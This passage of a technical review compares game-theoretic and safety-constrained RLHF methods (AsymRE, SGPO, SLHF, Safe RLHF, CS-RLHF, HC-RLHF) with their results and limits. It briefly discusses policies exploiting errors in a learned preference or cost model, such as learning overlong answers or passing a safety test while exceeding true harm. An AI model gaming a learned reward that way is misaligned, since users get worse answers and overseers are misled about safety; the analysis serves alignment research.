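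The paper tests this prediction on a binary tree with six steps, where the better action at each step earns 1 and the other earns −1. The behaviour policy picks the better action 97% of the time. The table gives median results for 128 groups of eight trajectories.

| Baseline shift | Shortfall in return | Expected steps with an unrecorded action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.366 | 0.853 |
| A tenth of the theoretical value | 0.0027 | 0.0033 |
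| The theoretical value | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 100 times the theoretical value | 0.043 | 0.000003 |
| Pure imitation | 0.057 | 0 |

More data did not make the shift unnecessary. In a version where the behaviour policy errs once in 1,000 steps, the unshifted method still fell short by about 1.5 with a million prompts, because moving probability towards unrecorded actions barely changes the variance it minimises. When the data hardly covered the optimal policy, the shift did not help, and the shortfall was 0.77 with it and 0.78 without. Both results agree with the theory, although a tree with 64 trajectories is much simpler than a language model.

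Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B with AsymRE, and they recommend a conservatively low baseline. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports an off-policy test in which AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. AsymRE scored higher on four benchmarks and lower on the three from the AMC and AIME competitions. This is weak evidence for pessimism, since other effects of the baseline could explain the mixed result. The original AsymRE also omits the penalty $\alpha$, on which the equivalence depends.

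### A worst-case distribution of preferences

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), by Chu, Zhang and colleagues, presents SGPO, a framework for training data with unreliable labels in which the follower controls the preferences themselves. Preference gaps measure how strongly one answer beats another. The follower can replace the observed distribution of gaps with any distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$, which means changing the gaps by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it can shrink every gap by 0.1, or one gap in ten by 1.

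If the true distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the data, the policy's loss compared with the best policy is guaranteed to be of order $\varepsilon$. The follower's choice is also within $\varepsilon$ of the data, so the two distributions are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If changing a gap by one unit changes the policy's payoff by at most $L$, the loss is at most $2L\varepsilon$.

However, a policy trained on the unaltered data satisfies the same bound, because replacing the observed distribution with the true one changes this policy's payoff and the best policy's payoff by at most $L\varepsilon$ each. The order of the loss alone is therefore no reason to prefer SGPO, although its follower does provide a lower bound on the policy's payoff.

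The practical algorithm starts with 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, about a thirtieth of the dataset's labels. The model then labels further answers itself, and the follower reweights those labels adversarially. After three rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 was 35.8% for Mistral-7B and 40.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These results support the method's data efficiency but do not measure how much the follower contributes to it.

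### A follower that looks for disagreement

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a game to find errors in preference models. The leader answers a prompt, then the follower sees the prompt and the answer and writes a second answer. Five preference models each estimate how likely a person is to prefer the first answer. The follower maximises the variance of the five estimates and the leader minimises it. Comparisons with high variance become candidates for human labelling.

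If the objective penalises both players for departing from their reference policies, the game has a unique equilibrium. Formenti and colleagues prove that their algorithm's latest policies converge to it at a geometric rate when every answer has its own probability and the follower learns faster than the leader. The theorem does not show that disagreement between models indicates error, and five models can agree on a wrong preference.

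Disagreement within the ensemble was nevertheless informative in their tests. The preference models were built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a larger language model was used in place of human judges. Among 37,614 held-out comparisons, the ensemble's average agreed with the judge on 92.0% of the tenth with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the tenth with the highest.

Formenti and colleagues then trained both players from the same 1.5B model. The share of comparisons with high variance rose from 10.0% before training to 33.7% after. The share of all comparisons that were both high in variance and wrongly judged by the ensemble rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

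That is a gain per generated comparison, but human labels are usually the scarce resource. Errors made up 29.7% of the trained pair's high-variance comparisons and 34.3% of the untrained pair's unfiltered comparisons, so someone with a fixed labelling budget would have found more errors by labelling random comparisons from the untrained pair. The errors found with the trained pair may still be more useful, but Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models to see whether the new labels help.

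Formenti and colleagues also consider rewarding the follower when the ensemble's average is close to 50%. This measure detected errors better than variance did on the held-out comparisons, but in the game the follower could get the maximum payoff by copying the leader's answer. Rewarding variance avoids this because all five models give identical answers exactly 50%, so the variance is zero.

### A second policy that answers the first

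Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give the follower a more direct aim, which is to write an answer that people prefer to the leader's. The leader tries to write an answer that is hard to improve on. With $p(y\succ y')$ as the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and without the usual charges for departing from reference policies, the game (SLHF) is

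$$\max_\pi\min_\omega\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid y)}\big[p(y\succ y')\big].$$

The follower $\omega$ sees the leader's actual answer as well as the probabilities it was drawn from, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. In Garrido-Merchán's example, by contrast, the leader benefited from committing to a mixture.

The game is useful when collective preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The leader chooses A because it wins 40% of the votes against its strongest rival, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. The follower replies with C, then offers B if the user asks for another improvement, so three attempts show every user their favourite. The Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game gives B a probability of only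 20%, so three independent samples from it include B 49% of the time.

Both players treat $p$ as correct, and neither considers other preference functions that fit the data, so this is not pessimism about a reward. If the preference model overrates long answers, the leader and the follower can both learn to write long answers. The solution is unique when both players incur a positive penalty, but uniqueness does not show that $p$ is accurate. For the published algorithm, Pásztor and colleagues claim convergence only for averages of the policies over training. Formenti and colleagues later proved convergence of the latest policies for their own algorithm in the same game, again for policies with a separate probability for every answer.

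In experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the leader's answers beat the original model's in 73% of comparisons and roughly tied with those of a Nash method. The follower's answers beat the original model's in 80% of comparisons and the leader's in 60%. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with. The same preference model guided the training and judged these comparisons, so they could not show whether the policies had exploited its errors.

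In a larger experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8B Tulu 3 model and tested it on separate benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare answers and corrects the score for length. IFEval automatically checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.8 | 67.5 |
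| Leader | 35.0 | 71.7 |
| Follower | 44.6 | 61.9 |

The follower's answers scored highest with the judge but followed instructions least reliably. Training did not cause the whole drop in instruction following, since the untrained model scored only 59.9 on IFEval when it played the follower.

### Limits on harm

None of these games includes a cost. Methods that limit the harm of a language model's answers mostly use a learned cost score. Safe RLHF, CS-RLHF and HC-RLHF all constrain such a score, but none of them bounds true harm without a further assumption about the score's accuracy.

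Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced the approach that later work followed in *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2023). They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. People also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, which fixes the zero point of the cost scale. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on cost during training. After three rounds starting from Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%.

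The measured improvement is large, but the method does not guarantee it. It constrains the average learned cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025), Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed rectified penalty, as WSAC does, and train a new cost model intended to respond to meaning instead of keywords. The violation has the usual bound of $1/\lambda$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy meets the limit. Under standard conditions, a large enough $\lambda$ removes the violation. Pandit and colleagues report that their method, CS-RLHF, was at least five times as efficient as leading models against ordinary and jailbreak prompts.

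The certificate applies only to the exact optimum of the penalised problem, which training may not find, and only to the learned cost. Unlike WSAC, CS-RLHF has no follower that raises the cost estimate. If its cost model gives a harmful answer a score of −0.5, raising $\lambda$ does not help, because the penalty for that answer is still zero.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, June 2025) introduced HC-RLHF, which deals with the gap between the optimum and the trained model. The method first trains the model under a cost limit stricter than the real one. It then runs a separate safety test and accepts the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the real limit. The probability of returning an unsafe model is at most a level the user chooses.

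For a simple version of such a test, suppose costs lie between −1 and 1, the limit is zero and the permitted chance of error is 5%. With $n$ independent test answers, Hoeffding's inequality accepts the model if

$$\text{average cost}+2\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2n}}\le0.$$

The average must be −0.077 or lower with 1,000 answers, and −0.024 or lower with 10,000. The test uses fresh answers from the finished model, which a developer can generate without releasing the model, and needs no pessimistic critic or assumption about how training went. Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and report that it returned safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

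"Unsafe" still means a high average score from the learned cost model. If that model understates harm by 0.1 on average, a policy can pass the test and exceed the true limit by 0.1. Latham and Moharrami's one-step guarantee covers the true constrained reward only if their assumption of linear rewards holds. Having people rate the test answers would fix the problem more directly for HC-RLHF. The same confidence bound would then apply to harm as the raters judge it, for prompts like those in the test but not for prompts an attacker designs afterwards.
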